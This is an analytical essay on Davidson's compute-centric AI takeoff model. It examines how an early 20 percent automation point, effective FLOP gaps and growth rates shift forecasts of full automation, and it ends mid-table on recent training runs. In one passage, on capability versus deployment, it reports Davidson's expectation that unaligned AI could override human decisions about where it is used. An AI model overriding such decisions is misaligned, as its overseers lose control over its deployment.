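# What placing 20 percent automation in the mid-2020s implies for the date of full automation

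## The 20 percent point, effective compute and the original forecast

Full automation, as AI forecasters use the term, is the point at which AI systems could take over all the cognitive work that people do for pay. One way to forecast its date is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such systems, project how fast the largest training runs (in which developers fit an AI model to data) will grow, and find the year when the projection reaches the estimate. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used this method, basing its estimate of the required computation on comparisons to brains and evolution.

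Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. In this framework, the date of full automation depends on when AI reaches 20 percent, how much more computation the rest requires, and how quickly developers can supply it. With Davidson's own inputs, AI reaches the 20 percent point in the late 2030s. Placing that point in the mid-2020s, at training runs of roughly the size that companies already carry out, moves the first input by more than a decade. How this affects the date of full automation depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

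### Effective compute

Forecasters count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. The totals are very large, so forecasters write them in powers of ten, with 1e26 FLOP meaning a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM. When Davidson wrote, the largest publicly known training run had used about 3e24 FLOP.

A raw count of operations doesn't capture the better algorithms researchers keep finding, which get more out of each operation. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is the physical FLOP of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to 2020. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

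Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run in 2025 and its chips deliver 1e17 FLOP per dollar. The run uses 1e25 physical FLOP. At ten effective FLOP per physical FLOP, that is 1e26 effective FLOP, so a company with 2020 algorithms would have needed ten times as much hardware for an equally capable system. If the company then triples its budget, buys chips that do twice as much per dollar, and improves its algorithms fivefold, the three gains multiply and effective compute rises by a factor of 30, or about one and a half OOMs.

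Davidson's thresholds are all in 2020 terms, so a real training run's physical FLOP must be converted to effective FLOP before the two are compared. At his illustrative exchange rate, a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 would count as 1e27 effective FLOP. Comparing the raw figure with the threshold would understate the run by a factor of 10.

Effective compute also rests on a substantial assumption. Davidson supposes that some amount of computation, however enormous, would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with it. Better algorithms then only reduce the amount needed. The scale can't account for a new paradigm that did what no amount of 2020-style training could do, or for a shortage of training data. Davidson lists both as limitations. I don't think they make the scale useless, but they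 do mean that a threshold such as 1e36 effective FLOP is a guess about how much computation a hypothetical training run using 2020 ideas would need.

### What counts as 20 percent

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement.

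AI can "readily perform" such a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing it. Suppose people write a billion work emails a day and AI writes them just as well, but the world's available chips can run only enough AI to write a hundred million a day. AI can then readily perform email writing but cannot yet readily automate it.

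In most of Davidson's simulations the extra condition makes little difference, because training a system takes so much more computation than running it that whoever can train it can also run a great many copies. He notes that this stops being true when the training requirement is low. A 20 percent point in the mid-2020s implies a low requirement for that level of AI, so the supply of chips for running the systems needs checking separately.

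The percentage is a share of 2020 earnings. A task's weight is the money people earned doing it that year, divided by all the money people earned. If the world's workers earned $50 trillion, including $500 billion for hours spent on bookkeeping, bookkeeping has a weight of 1 percent, however many people did it. Davidson keeps the weights at their 2020 values because automation changes how much each task contributes to the economy. Tasks that machines do cheaply and in bulk, such as growing food, shrink as a share of the economy, while health care and education grow. If the weights changed too, the automated share could stay flat even as AI took over more tasks.

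Davidson grants that the measure has weaknesses. The economy keeps producing new tasks, which a list from 2020 leaves out. He partly addresses this by treating new tasks as new uses of old tasks that AI cannot yet do. Automating one task may also make related tasks easier to automate, an effect his model leaves out. The most important weakness for dating the 20 percent point is that the percentage is hard to measure. In principle, an economist could go through the tasks people do at work and judge whether AI could do each one within a year's adjustment. Davidson accepts that this would involve many arbitrary judgement calls, and two careful people could reach quite different percentages.

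He calls the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary as well. A starting point of 5 percent would be too low, because AI might reach it through one isolated success such as automated driving. At 50 percent, the world might already be going through the transformation that the forecast is meant to anticipate. Twenty percent lies between the two and is easy to convert into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI could add a fifth of $50 trillion, or $10 trillion, each year if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. This rough figure overstates the gain because many tasks have a physical component, and understates it because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. A different calculation in the full report, in which workers move to the remaining 80 percent of tasks, gives about $20 trillion before similar corrections.

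By the same arithmetic, 1 percent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, from which Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because revenue reflects what customers have already bought, while the definition covers what they could put in place within a year. Davidson acknowledges that AI may add more to output than its sales suggest, but relies on how far the market estimates fall below $500 billion.

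### Capability, use and AI research

The 20 percent point describes what AI could do, but people often use two other quantities in its place: the share of work in which organisations have deployed AI, and the share of AI research that AI could automate.

Davidson (2023), in the companion post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, expects capability to go from 20 to 100 percent in about three years. He expects actual deployment to take about ten years to go from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, if the systems are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and firms that stand to lose their place will resist deployment, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems with a good safety record.

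He is not confident about the ten years. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release far more capable ones all at once, and very capable systems might persuade regulators to allow their use. If the systems are not aligned, he expects their impact to grow faster than their capabilities did, because they could at some point override human decisions about where to use them.

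Figures on AI use are therefore weak evidence about the 20 percent point. Use may stay low for years while firms adapt to highly capable AI. It can also be high when AI has little capability in Davidson's sense, since a person who consults an AI system while doing a task is still doing the task.

AI research is likely to be automated sooner than the rest of the economy. There is plenty of code to train on, little of the work involves handling physical objects, and the researchers know their own tasks and face few regulatory barriers to automating them. Davidson expects that by the time AI could readily automate 20 percent of all cognitive work, it will have automated a larger share of the cognitive tasks in AI research, or at least an equal one. His conservative guess is 20 percent, which would make the research about 1.3 times as fast, and his somewhat aggressive guess is 40 percent, which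 would make it about 1.8 times as fast. When AI has taken over a fifth of the work in an AI laboratory, it therefore probably can't yet readily automate a fifth of all cognitive work.

The choice of measure affects both when automation reaches 20 percent and how long it then takes to reach 100 percent. In Davidson's main set of simulations, the median time from 20 to 100 percent is 2.9 years for the general economy and 4.3 years for research on AI software and hardware.

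### The 2023 forecast

Davidson's dates come from the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI investment, hardware, algorithms and automation that the research group Epoch programmed and put online. In the best-guess run, AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 1e32 effective FLOP, and all of them at 1e36. This difference of four orders of magnitude is the effective FLOP gap. Davidson considered gaps of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

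The model also sets the gap from about 1 percent to 20 percent at half the gap from 20 to 100 percent, so in the best-guess run AI reaches 1 percent of tasks at roughly 1e30 effective FLOP. Davidson thought the lower gap was really at least as long as the upper one. He used the shorter version because a longer one, combined with a low requirement for full automation, would have implied that AI systems at the time could already do much more than 1 percent of the work.

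Davidson places what he calls wake-up, the moment when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth, somewhere on that lower stretch. When he wrote, annual investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars. He put AI's potential value in the tens of trillions and expected spending to rise steeply once people noticed the gap. The model sets wake-up at 6 percent of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it hits a ceiling, and spending on hardware research grows at about 17 percent a year instead of 4. Because a level of automation triggers wake-up, an earlier 20 percent point in the model normally means an earlier investment boom. Real investors might respond at a level of automation above or below 6 percent.

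With these inputs, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. Going from 20 to 100 percent takes about five years, so AI would reach 20 percent in about 2039.

Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation). He repeated this with a lower requirement for full automation because some people thought his original figure was too high.

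| | Full automation requirement (effective FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess run | 1e36 | – | 2044 | – |
| Main Monte Carlo | median about 1e36 | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Lower-requirement Monte Carlo | median about 1e31 | 2027 | 2033.7 | 2054.9 |

*Year in which AI could first readily automate all cognitive tasks, from Davidson's 2023 summary. The best-guess run gives a single date, shown in the median column.*

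Cutting the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by nearly ten years and shortens the median time between 20 and 100 percent automation from 2.9 years to 1.7. The spread within each row is even wider, so the date 2043 alone leaves out most of what Davidson reported.

These results depend on his judgement that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of the economy in 2023. Whenever a random draw implied that AI could already exceed that 1 percent, or readily automate more than 5 percent of AI research and development, he kept the requirement for full automation and redrew the other inputs. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, because draws that combined a low requirement with a wide gap implied too much past automation.

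A 20 percent point in the mid-2020s is about thirteen years earlier than in the best-guess run. At ten effective FLOP per physical FLOP, a training run of 1e26 physical FLOP equals 1e27 effective FLOP. That is five OOMs below the 1e32 at which the best-guess run reaches 20 percent, and three below the level at which it reaches 1 percent. The framework allows for a 20 percent point this early, though it was a remote possibility with the inputs Davidson found most plausible in 2023. In 1 percent of the main simulations, full automation arrived before the end of 2025, so the 20 percent point came even earlier.

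## How the full-automation date is computed from the 20 percent point

Once a forecaster has a date for the 20 percent point, it takes one division and one addition to get a date for full automation. Dividing the effective FLOP gap by the yearly growth of effective compute, both in OOMs, gives the number of years developers need to cross the gap:

full-automation year = year of the 20 percent point + (gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year)

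If AI reaches 20 percent automation in 2025, full automation comes once effective compute has grown by a further four orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes eight years, which puts full automation in 2033.

Counting in OOMs also lets a forecaster add the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, the three factors that multiply to give effective compute. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, a weaker AI needs 1e30 effective FLOP and full automation needs 1e36. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow at 40 percent each, for a total of 110 percent. Crossing the six OOMs then takes about 13 years.

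These are continuous growth rates, like continuously compounded interest, so a quantity growing at 110 percent a year triples every year. Dividing the rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to about 0.48 OOMs a year. Treating the 110 percent as ordinary yearly growth would give only 0.32 OOMs a year and put the crossing at nearly 19 years.

The formula covers only training. It assumes that organisations will soon have enough chips to run the trained systems, which is less certain if the 20 percent point comes early.

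| Gap (OOMs) | 20 percent in 2025, 0.5 OOMs a year | 20 percent in 2025, 1.08 OOMs a year | 20 percent in 2030, 0.5 OOMs a year | 20 percent in 2030, 1.08 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2029 | 2026.9 | 2034 | 2031.9 |
| 4 | 2033 | 2028.7 | 2038 | 2033.7 |
| 6 | 2037 | 2030.6 | 2042 | 2035.6 |
| 8 | 2041 | 2032.4 | 2046 | 2037.4 |

*Year of full automation. All entries are arithmetic from the formula, counting from the start of 2025 or 2030.*

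At the slower rate, effective compute roughly triples each year, which is Davidson's average for crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude without help from AI. At the faster rate, it grows twelvefold a year, combining fourfold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Each additional OOM in the gap delays full automation by two years at the slower rate and about eleven months at the faster one. Increasing the gap from one OOM to eight, the ends of Davidson's plausible range, therefore delays it by 14 years or about six and a half. Either shift is larger than the one from moving the 20 percent point from 2025 to 2030, so people who agree on when AI reached 20 percent can still disagree by a decade about full automation.

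With a two-OOM gap and the faster rate, a 20 percent point at the start of 2025 implies full automation before the end of 2026. Anyone who finds that incredible has to reject one of the three inputs, but it could be the gap or the growth rate rather than the 20 percent point. Growth could also be slower than any rate in the table. The *Takeoff speeds report* converts the compute projections in Cotra's biological anchors report to 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later. At those rates, a four-OOM gap takes 11 or 15 years to cross, so a 20 percent point in 2025 implies full automation in 2036 or 2040.

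### Why a five-year delay can cost more than five years

In the table, moving the 20 percent point from 2025 to 2030 moves every full-automation date by exactly five years, because the growth rate stays the same. In practice, the rate may change. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.08 OOMs a year now but by only 0.5 from 2030 onwards. With a four-OOM gap, a 20 percent point in 2025 gives full automation in about 2028.7, and a 20 percent point in 2030 gives 2038. Starting five years later therefore delays full automation by more than nine years, because closing the gap takes eight years at the slower rate instead of less than four.

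When the gap is wider, a later start delays full automation even more. Developers would gain 5.4 OOMs in the five years before 2030 but would need 10.8 years to gain as much after 2030. If the gap is six OOMs, an AI industry that starts crossing it in 2025 has 0.6 OOMs left in 2030 and finishes in about 2031, while one that starts in 2030 finishes in 2042.

One reason to expect such a slowdown is that companies have enlarged their training runs partly by using a bigger share of the world's AI chips for a single run, which they can't keep doing once that share is large. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could still rise by three or four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 there would be room for only one or two. If AI reaches 20 percent late, developers will probably have used up most of this source of growth, leaving less of it for the move to full automation than if AI had reached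 20 percent early.

Growth in effective compute could also speed up, in which case delaying the 20 percent point would delay full automation by a shorter time. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until 2030 and 1.08 afterwards, a four-OOM gap that starts in 2025 ends in about 2031.4, and one that starts in 2030 ends in about 2033.7. The five-year delay at the start becomes a delay of little more than two years at the end. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* includes a similar speed-up. It puts growth over the preceding decade at about 1 OOM a year, with 0.5 from spending, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper compute. During the crossing from 20 percent to full automation, growth rises to 1.3 OOMs a year, with 0.3 from spending, 0.8 from algorithms and 0.2 from cheaper compute.

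Most of that acceleration comes from AI doing part of the research, so it arrives when AI becomes capable enough, while the shortage of spare chips depends much more on the year. A late start therefore runs into the shortage but gains little extra acceleration. This makes it more likely that starting five years later delays full automation by more than five years, although a large expansion of chip production by 2030 could cancel the extra delay.

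### Davidson's crossing times

Davidson first estimated the crossing time with what he calls a toy model, in which only human investment drives progress. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while companies are raising the share of chips they devote to it, and by about 0.4 afterwards. The larger share supplies one of the four OOMs. Everything else supplies the other three at 0.4 a year, so the crossing takes about eight years, at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

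The average of 0.5 OOMs per year applies to a four-OOM gap and needs correcting for gaps of other sizes. Davidson estimates that developers could cross a two-OOM gap in two to three years, because so much of it would come from the chip share, while the formula with a flat 0.5 gives four years. For an eight-OOM gap, the toy model's arithmetic gives about 17.5 years and the formula gives 16.

His Full Takeoff Model includes complications that the toy model leaves out, such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them, and the duplicated effort when more people work on the same research. Going from 20 percent to full automation takes about 12 years without AI automation, and about five when AI does some of the research and raises economic output. The Monte Carlo simulation, which uses a smaller median gap and allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work,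 has a median of about three years.

| Estimate | Years from 20 to 100 percent | Date from 2024 | Date from 2025 | Date from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 8 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 12 | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | 5 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Monte Carlo, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 2024.8 | 2025.8 | 2026.8 |
| Monte Carlo, median | 2.9 | 2026.9 | 2027.9 | 2028.9 |
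| Monte Carlo, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 2036.5 | 2037.5 | 2038.5 |

*The crossing times are Davidson's. The dates are arithmetic, adding each crossing time to the start of the year. The percentiles cover only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. Davidson's summary text rounds the 90th percentile differently, to about 11 years.*

Two of the 10th-percentile dates have already passed without full automation. Someone who places the 20 percent point in 2024 or 2025 therefore has to rule out the fastest transitions from 20 percent to full automation, and should expect the transition to take somewhat longer than the original median.

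Davidson adjusted the simulation results for things the model leaves out, including sudden jumps in capability and the ordinary delays of building and deploying systems. His adjusted median is still three years, but his 90th percentile is 20 years. Adding 20 years to 2025 gives 2045, a year later than the best-guess run's original date for full automation. His estimates therefore allow for full automation in the 2040s after a 20 percent point in 2025, though he would have thought it unlikely. The *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* slides have a similar spread. In their conservative case, eight OOMs at 0.5 a year take 16 years, and in their aggressive case, one OOM at two a year takes six months.

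These crossing times come mostly from simulations in which AI reaches 20 percent much later than 2025, so they may not apply when it reaches 20 percent early. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that the easier it is to build AI that can do all tasks, the less room there is for a wide gap between 20 percent and full automation, and the faster the crossing. Davidson put the chance of a crossing in under three years at about 50 percent with a median requirement of about 1e36 effective FLOP for full automation, and at about 70 percent with a median near 1e31.

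The Monte Carlo run with the lower requirement is therefore a better guide to what the framework implies for an early 20 percent point. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the crossing are 0.5, 1.7 and 6.1 years, which put full automation at 2025.5, 2026.7 and 2031.1 if AI reached 20 percent at the start of 2025. The first two dates have also passed, so either the crossing takes longer than that run's median, or AI did not reach 20 percent by the start of 2025.

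### What a run of 1e26 FLOP is worth in 2020 terms

So far the calculation has used only the date of the 20 percent point and the size of the gap. Comparing a real training run with Davidson's requirement of 1e36 also means converting the run's compute into 2020 terms, and the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved.

Davidson made the deliberately conservative assumption that the efficiency of algorithms relevant to full automation doubles every 2.5 years. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 4 from 2020 to 2025, so a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 4e26 effective FLOP. If efficiency instead triples every year, it grows by a factor of 243 over those five years, and the same run counts as about 2.4e28 effective FLOP. The two assumptions give results nearly two orders of magnitude apart for the same physical computation. Davidson's illustrative exchange rate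 of 10 effective FLOP per physical FLOP lies between the factors of 4 and 243, nearer the lower one.

The base year can also cause mistakes. Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms, but the public version of the model, described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, uses 2022 FLOP. A requirement of 1e36 in 2022 terms equals about 1.7e36 in 2020 terms if algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, and 9e36 if they improve threefold a year. Confusing the two base years would move the computed date by about six months in the first case if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, and by nearly a year in the second if it grows by 1.08 OOMs a year. If the forecaster specifies only the gap, the base year doesn't matter, because the conversion multiplies both ends of the gap by the same factor.

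A published review of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, disputes the use of a single exchange rate. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so an algorithmic advance is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. The reviewer thinks better algorithms are worth more in larger runs, and cites measurements by Droppo and Elibol comparing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind current language models. Above a certain size, the larger the transformer's training run, the more extra compute an LSTM needs to match it. In the reviewer's formula, which measures both models' compute relative to the size at which they perform equally, the LSTM's compute is the transformer's raised to the power 1.18.

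An exponent of 1.18 has a large effect over many OOMs, even though it is close to 1. The reviewer calculates that a fixed exchange rate would understate the gain from this one change of design by a factor of about 150 between a run of 1e24 FLOP and one of 1e36. Three such changes would multiply to an error of several million. Over a four-OOM gap, the same arithmetic gives a factor of only about five for one change, which at 0.5 OOMs a year would bring the date forward by a little under a year and a half. One pair of designs is weak evidence for a general law. But if the reviewer is right, 2020-equivalent FLOP become less meaningful the further a forecaster extrapolates, and a requirement of 1e36 is a very long extrapolation.

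### A fixed gap or a fixed requirement

The effective compute required for full automation equals the effective compute at the 20 percent point multiplied by the gap. If AI reached 20 percent with a run of 4e26 effective FLOP, rather than the 1e32 in Davidson's best-guess run, his gap and his requirement couldn't both stay the same. Keeping the four-OOM gap would lower the requirement to 4e30, while keeping the requirement at 1e36 would widen the gap to 9.4 OOMs.

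Most people who conclude from an early 20 percent point that full automation is near are assuming, usually without noticing, that the gap between the two is unchanged. They take the early point as evidence that the whole range of cognitive work is easier to automate than Davidson thought. But the evidence could apply only to the easiest fifth of the work. Language models may be unusually good at drafting, coding and summarising, while running a company or repairing a boiler remains as far out of reach as before.

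In the second interpretation, with no feedback from AI to research or investment, moving the 20 percent point does nothing to the date of full automation. Effective compute grows along the same path as before and reaches 1e36 in the same year. An earlier 20 percent point adds exactly as many years to the crossing as it takes off the start, so the calculation reduces to

full-automation year = present year + (OOMs between today's largest run and the requirement ÷ OOMs gained per year)

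in which the 20 percent point no longer appears.

| | Algorithms double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows 0.5 OOMs a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 1.08 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025, in 2020 terms | 4e26 | 2.4e28 |
| Requirement with a four-OOM gap | 4e30 | 2.4e32 |
| Full automation with a four-OOM gap | 2033 | 2028.7 |
| Gap with a requirement of 1e36 | 9.4 OOMs | 7.6 OOMs |
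| Full automation with a requirement of 1e36 | 2043.8 | 2032 |

*All entries are arithmetic. They assume that a run of 1e26 FLOP at the start of 2025 is the 20 percent point and that AI does not speed up its own progress.*

Whether a forecaster keeps the gap or the requirement changes the date by almost eleven years if growth is slow, but by a little over three if growth is fast, because developers get through the extra OOMs sooner. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, even a forecaster who keeps Davidson's very high requirement gets a date in the early 2030s. In that case the growth rate brings the date forward, and the 20 percent point has no effect on it.

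Davidson varied both the compute requirement for full automation and the gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best-guess gap of four OOMs before taking the requirement into account, two to three OOMs if full automation needs only 1e30 effective FLOP, and five to six if it needs 1e38 or more. He reasoned that a low requirement leaves little room for a wide gap above existing systems, while a very high one suggests that some tasks need a kind of training that uses far more compute than others do.

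These conditional guesses also let us infer the requirement from the 20 percent point. A requirement of 1e30 effective FLOP with a gap of two or three OOMs puts the 20 percent point between 1e27 and 1e28, which is within the range for a 1e26 FLOP run of 2025 after conversion to effective FLOP. A requirement of 1e38 with a gap of five or six OOMs puts it at 1e32 or 1e33, far above any such run. So someone with Davidson's 2023 views who became convinced that AI had reached 20 percent automation in 2025 should have greatly lowered their estimate of the requirement and somewhat lowered their estimate of the gap. Full automation would then come between 2029 and 2031 at 0.5 OOMs a year, or between late 2026 and late 2027 at 1.08 OOMs a year.

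This is the best argument within the framework for treating an early 20 percent point as evidence about the date of full automation. It depends on judgements that Davidson called very uncertain and that he formed when he did not expect the 20 percent point to fall in the mid-2020s. A gap of 7.6 OOMs is at the upper end of his plausible range, and a gap of 9.4 OOMs is outside it.

### How feedback from AI changes the result

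When AI helps to improve AI, the date of full automation depends on the 20 percent point even if the requirement stays fixed. In Davidson's model, a wider gap then brings full automation sooner, although a wider gap would seem to take longer to cross.

A wider gap between 20 percent and full automation takes longer to cross, but it also starts much earlier. If full automation needs 1e36 effective FLOP, AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work at 1e32 with a four-OOM gap and at 1e29 with a seven-OOM gap. The wider gap therefore includes three more OOMs in which useful AI exists. During that time, AI attracts investment and does part of the research, so developers cover those OOMs faster than they would without it.

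A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Davidson found that AI automation makes the crossing from 20 percent to full automation about 2.5 times as fast. Suppose, then, that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year before the 20 percent point and by 1.25 afterwards, and that the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 4e26 effective FLOP.

| Gap (OOMs) | AI reaches 20 percent | Crossing time (years) | Full automation |
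|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2039.8 | 1.6 | 2041.4 |
| 4 | 2035.8 | 3.2 | 2039.0 |
| 7 | 2029.8 | 5.6 | 2035.4 |
| 9.4 | 2025.0 | 7.5 | 2032.5 |

*Arithmetic with a fixed requirement of 1e36 effective FLOP. These are not outputs of the Full Takeoff Model.*

Narrowing the gap from four OOMs to two shortens the crossing by 1.6 years and delays full automation by 2.4. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reports the same ratio from experiments with the full model, where shortening the crossing by two years delays full automation by three. The exact match is partly luck, because in the full model the speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks. But the simple version shows that a trade-off of that size arises because people have to cover each OOM removed from the gap without AI's help.

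How much an earlier 20 percent point changes the date of full automation depends on the assumptions. With a fixed gap and a constant growth rate, full automation comes one year sooner for each year sooner that AI reaches 20 percent. With a fixed requirement and no feedback, the date does not change. With a fixed requirement and a 2.5-fold speed-up, full automation comes about seven months sooner for each year gained at the 20 percent point.

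### Objections to the model

The reviewer noted that this counterintuitive result recurred throughout Davidson's work and recommended that he point it out each time. Davidson calls a small gap "aggressive" because it is crossed quickly, but when the requirement is held fixed, a small gap delays full automation. A reader who enters every aggressive value in the public model therefore won't get the earliest possible date.

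A more serious problem is that changing the requirement for full automation also changes the requirements for tasks below 20 percent, because the model always makes the distance from about 1 percent to 20 percent half the distance from 20 to 100. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, so that the requirement is 1e39, but sees no reason to change the 20 percent point at 1e32. The distance from 20 to 100 percent becomes 7 OOMs, so the distance from 1 to 20 percent grows from 2 OOMs to 3.5. The effective compute for automating 1 percent then drops from 1e30 to about 3e28. With these values, the public model puts wake-up about two and a half years earlier.

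Learning that the last tasks are harder gives a forecaster no reason to think that the first tasks are easier, or that investors will notice AI's value sooner. Davidson's rule has some justification when a single cause spreads all tasks further apart. But when a forecaster has learned something only about the hardest tasks, the rule also adds an investment boom to the forecast. Some of the benefit of a wide gap in the model is therefore an artefact of how Davidson spaced the tasks.

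If the 20 percent point is placed in 2025 and the requirement stays at 1e36, the same rule conflicts with Davidson's judgment that AI was still below 1 percent of all cognitive work in 2023. A gap of 9.4 OOMs between 20 percent and full automation implies a gap of 4.7 OOMs between 1 and 20 percent, which puts the 1 percent level at about 8e21 effective FLOP. By the figures in the *Takeoff speeds report*, training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 25 times as much, so AI would have passed 1 percent before 2020. Assuming faster algorithmic progress raises the 1 percent level to about 4e24, but the conflict remains because the largest run of 2022 would then count as about 2.7e25.

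A four-OOM gap fits the record better. It puts the 1 percent level at 4e24 FLOP if algorithmic progress is slow, which is close to the largest training run of 2022, and at 2.4e26 FLOP if progress is fast, which is well above that run. One can still keep the high requirement, but only by abandoning Davidson's spacing of the easier tasks, and then one can no longer rely on the model's dates for wake-up.

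Although a user of the model can widen the gap while "holding the requirement fixed" and leaving every other input alone, whatever makes the gap wide in the world may change other things too. Suppose the gap is wide because the remaining tasks depend on scarce data or on knowledge that nobody has written down. AI that has mastered the first 20 percent might then also be less useful in research, where the tasks it can't do would hold up the ones it can. The wider gap would still start the feedback earlier, but the feedback would be weaker, and full automation could come later. Davidson's result follows from his equations, but using it as a prediction also requires that the causes of a slow crossing don't slow research, and he doesn't argue for that.

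Some of the reviewer's other objections would make the date earlier. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new technique had led to full automation within a few years, perhaps something like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A steady improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a poor description of such an advance, because the advance changes what a system does with its training.

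The reviewer also wanted Davidson to turn on an option, off by default, that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished system more time to think. Davidson thought this might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and that including it would shorten his best-guess timeline by about five years. In the simple formula, at 0.5 OOMs a year, lowering the requirement by one to three OOMs brings full automation forward by two to six years, provided the 20 percent point stays where it is. If extra thinking time lowers both thresholds equally, the time between them doesn't change.

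Other objections imply that the crossing will take longer or that its length is harder to predict. The reviewer thought Davidson was probably underestimating the gap, and questioned his treatment of delays. Firms need time to rearrange work around AI, and Davidson allows for this partly by making the gap smaller, reasoning that AI is hard to use when it can take over only part of a job. A smaller gap and a delay may both shorten the measured crossing, but they can produce very different paths. Runaway growth requires each improvement to feed into the next almost at once. If researchers have to wait some minimum time before they can use each round of AI progress, growth can't become arbitrarily fast, however narrow the gap is.

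The model is hard to test. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still considered it close to the best that this kind of analysis could do. One suggestion was to start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicted the following decade, although Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit those years. Another was to look for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. One such prediction is the best-guess run's date of about 2039 for AI reaching 20 percent automation. If AI reached 20 percent in 2025, that date was wrong by about fourteen years. A forecaster who moves the starting date but keeps the gap, the growth rate and the five-year crossing from the same run needs a reason to think those inputs are still right.

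## Whether a training run near 1e26 FLOP can be the 20 percent point

An early date for 20 percent automation brings full automation forward only if AI has reached 20 percent or is about to. That depends on how much compute developers put into the largest training runs of 2024 to 2026, and on whether the resulting systems could take over a fifth of paid cognitive work. Outsiders can estimate the compute reasonably well for runs up to 2025. Nobody has measured the share of work directly, so forecasters infer it from benchmarks, spending and use, and these methods give different years.

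### The runs of 2023 to 2026

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest 2024 models on Epoch's list, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each took about 3.8e25. The first model that Epoch puts above 1e26 is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 after a run of about 4.6e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed later that year at about 5e26, and in July 2026 Epoch still listed it as the largest known run. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

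A training run near 1e26 FLOP therefore dates to 2025. Placing the 20 percent point in 2024 implies a run less than half that size, at least among the models with compute estimates. The size for 2026 is unknown. Epoch's list has no closed frontier models from that year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute each company uses without dividing it among training runs.

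Some of these compute estimates are uncertain. Epoch estimated Grok 3's compute from its hardware and training time, but it labels its estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models of known size. That error is tolerable on a scale of orders of magnitude (OOMs), since it amounts to about eight months of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year.

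The conversion into 2020 terms matters far more.

| Model | Release | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, algorithms double every 2.5 years | Effective FLOP, algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 4.8e25 | 5.7e26 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.2e26 | 3.1e27 |
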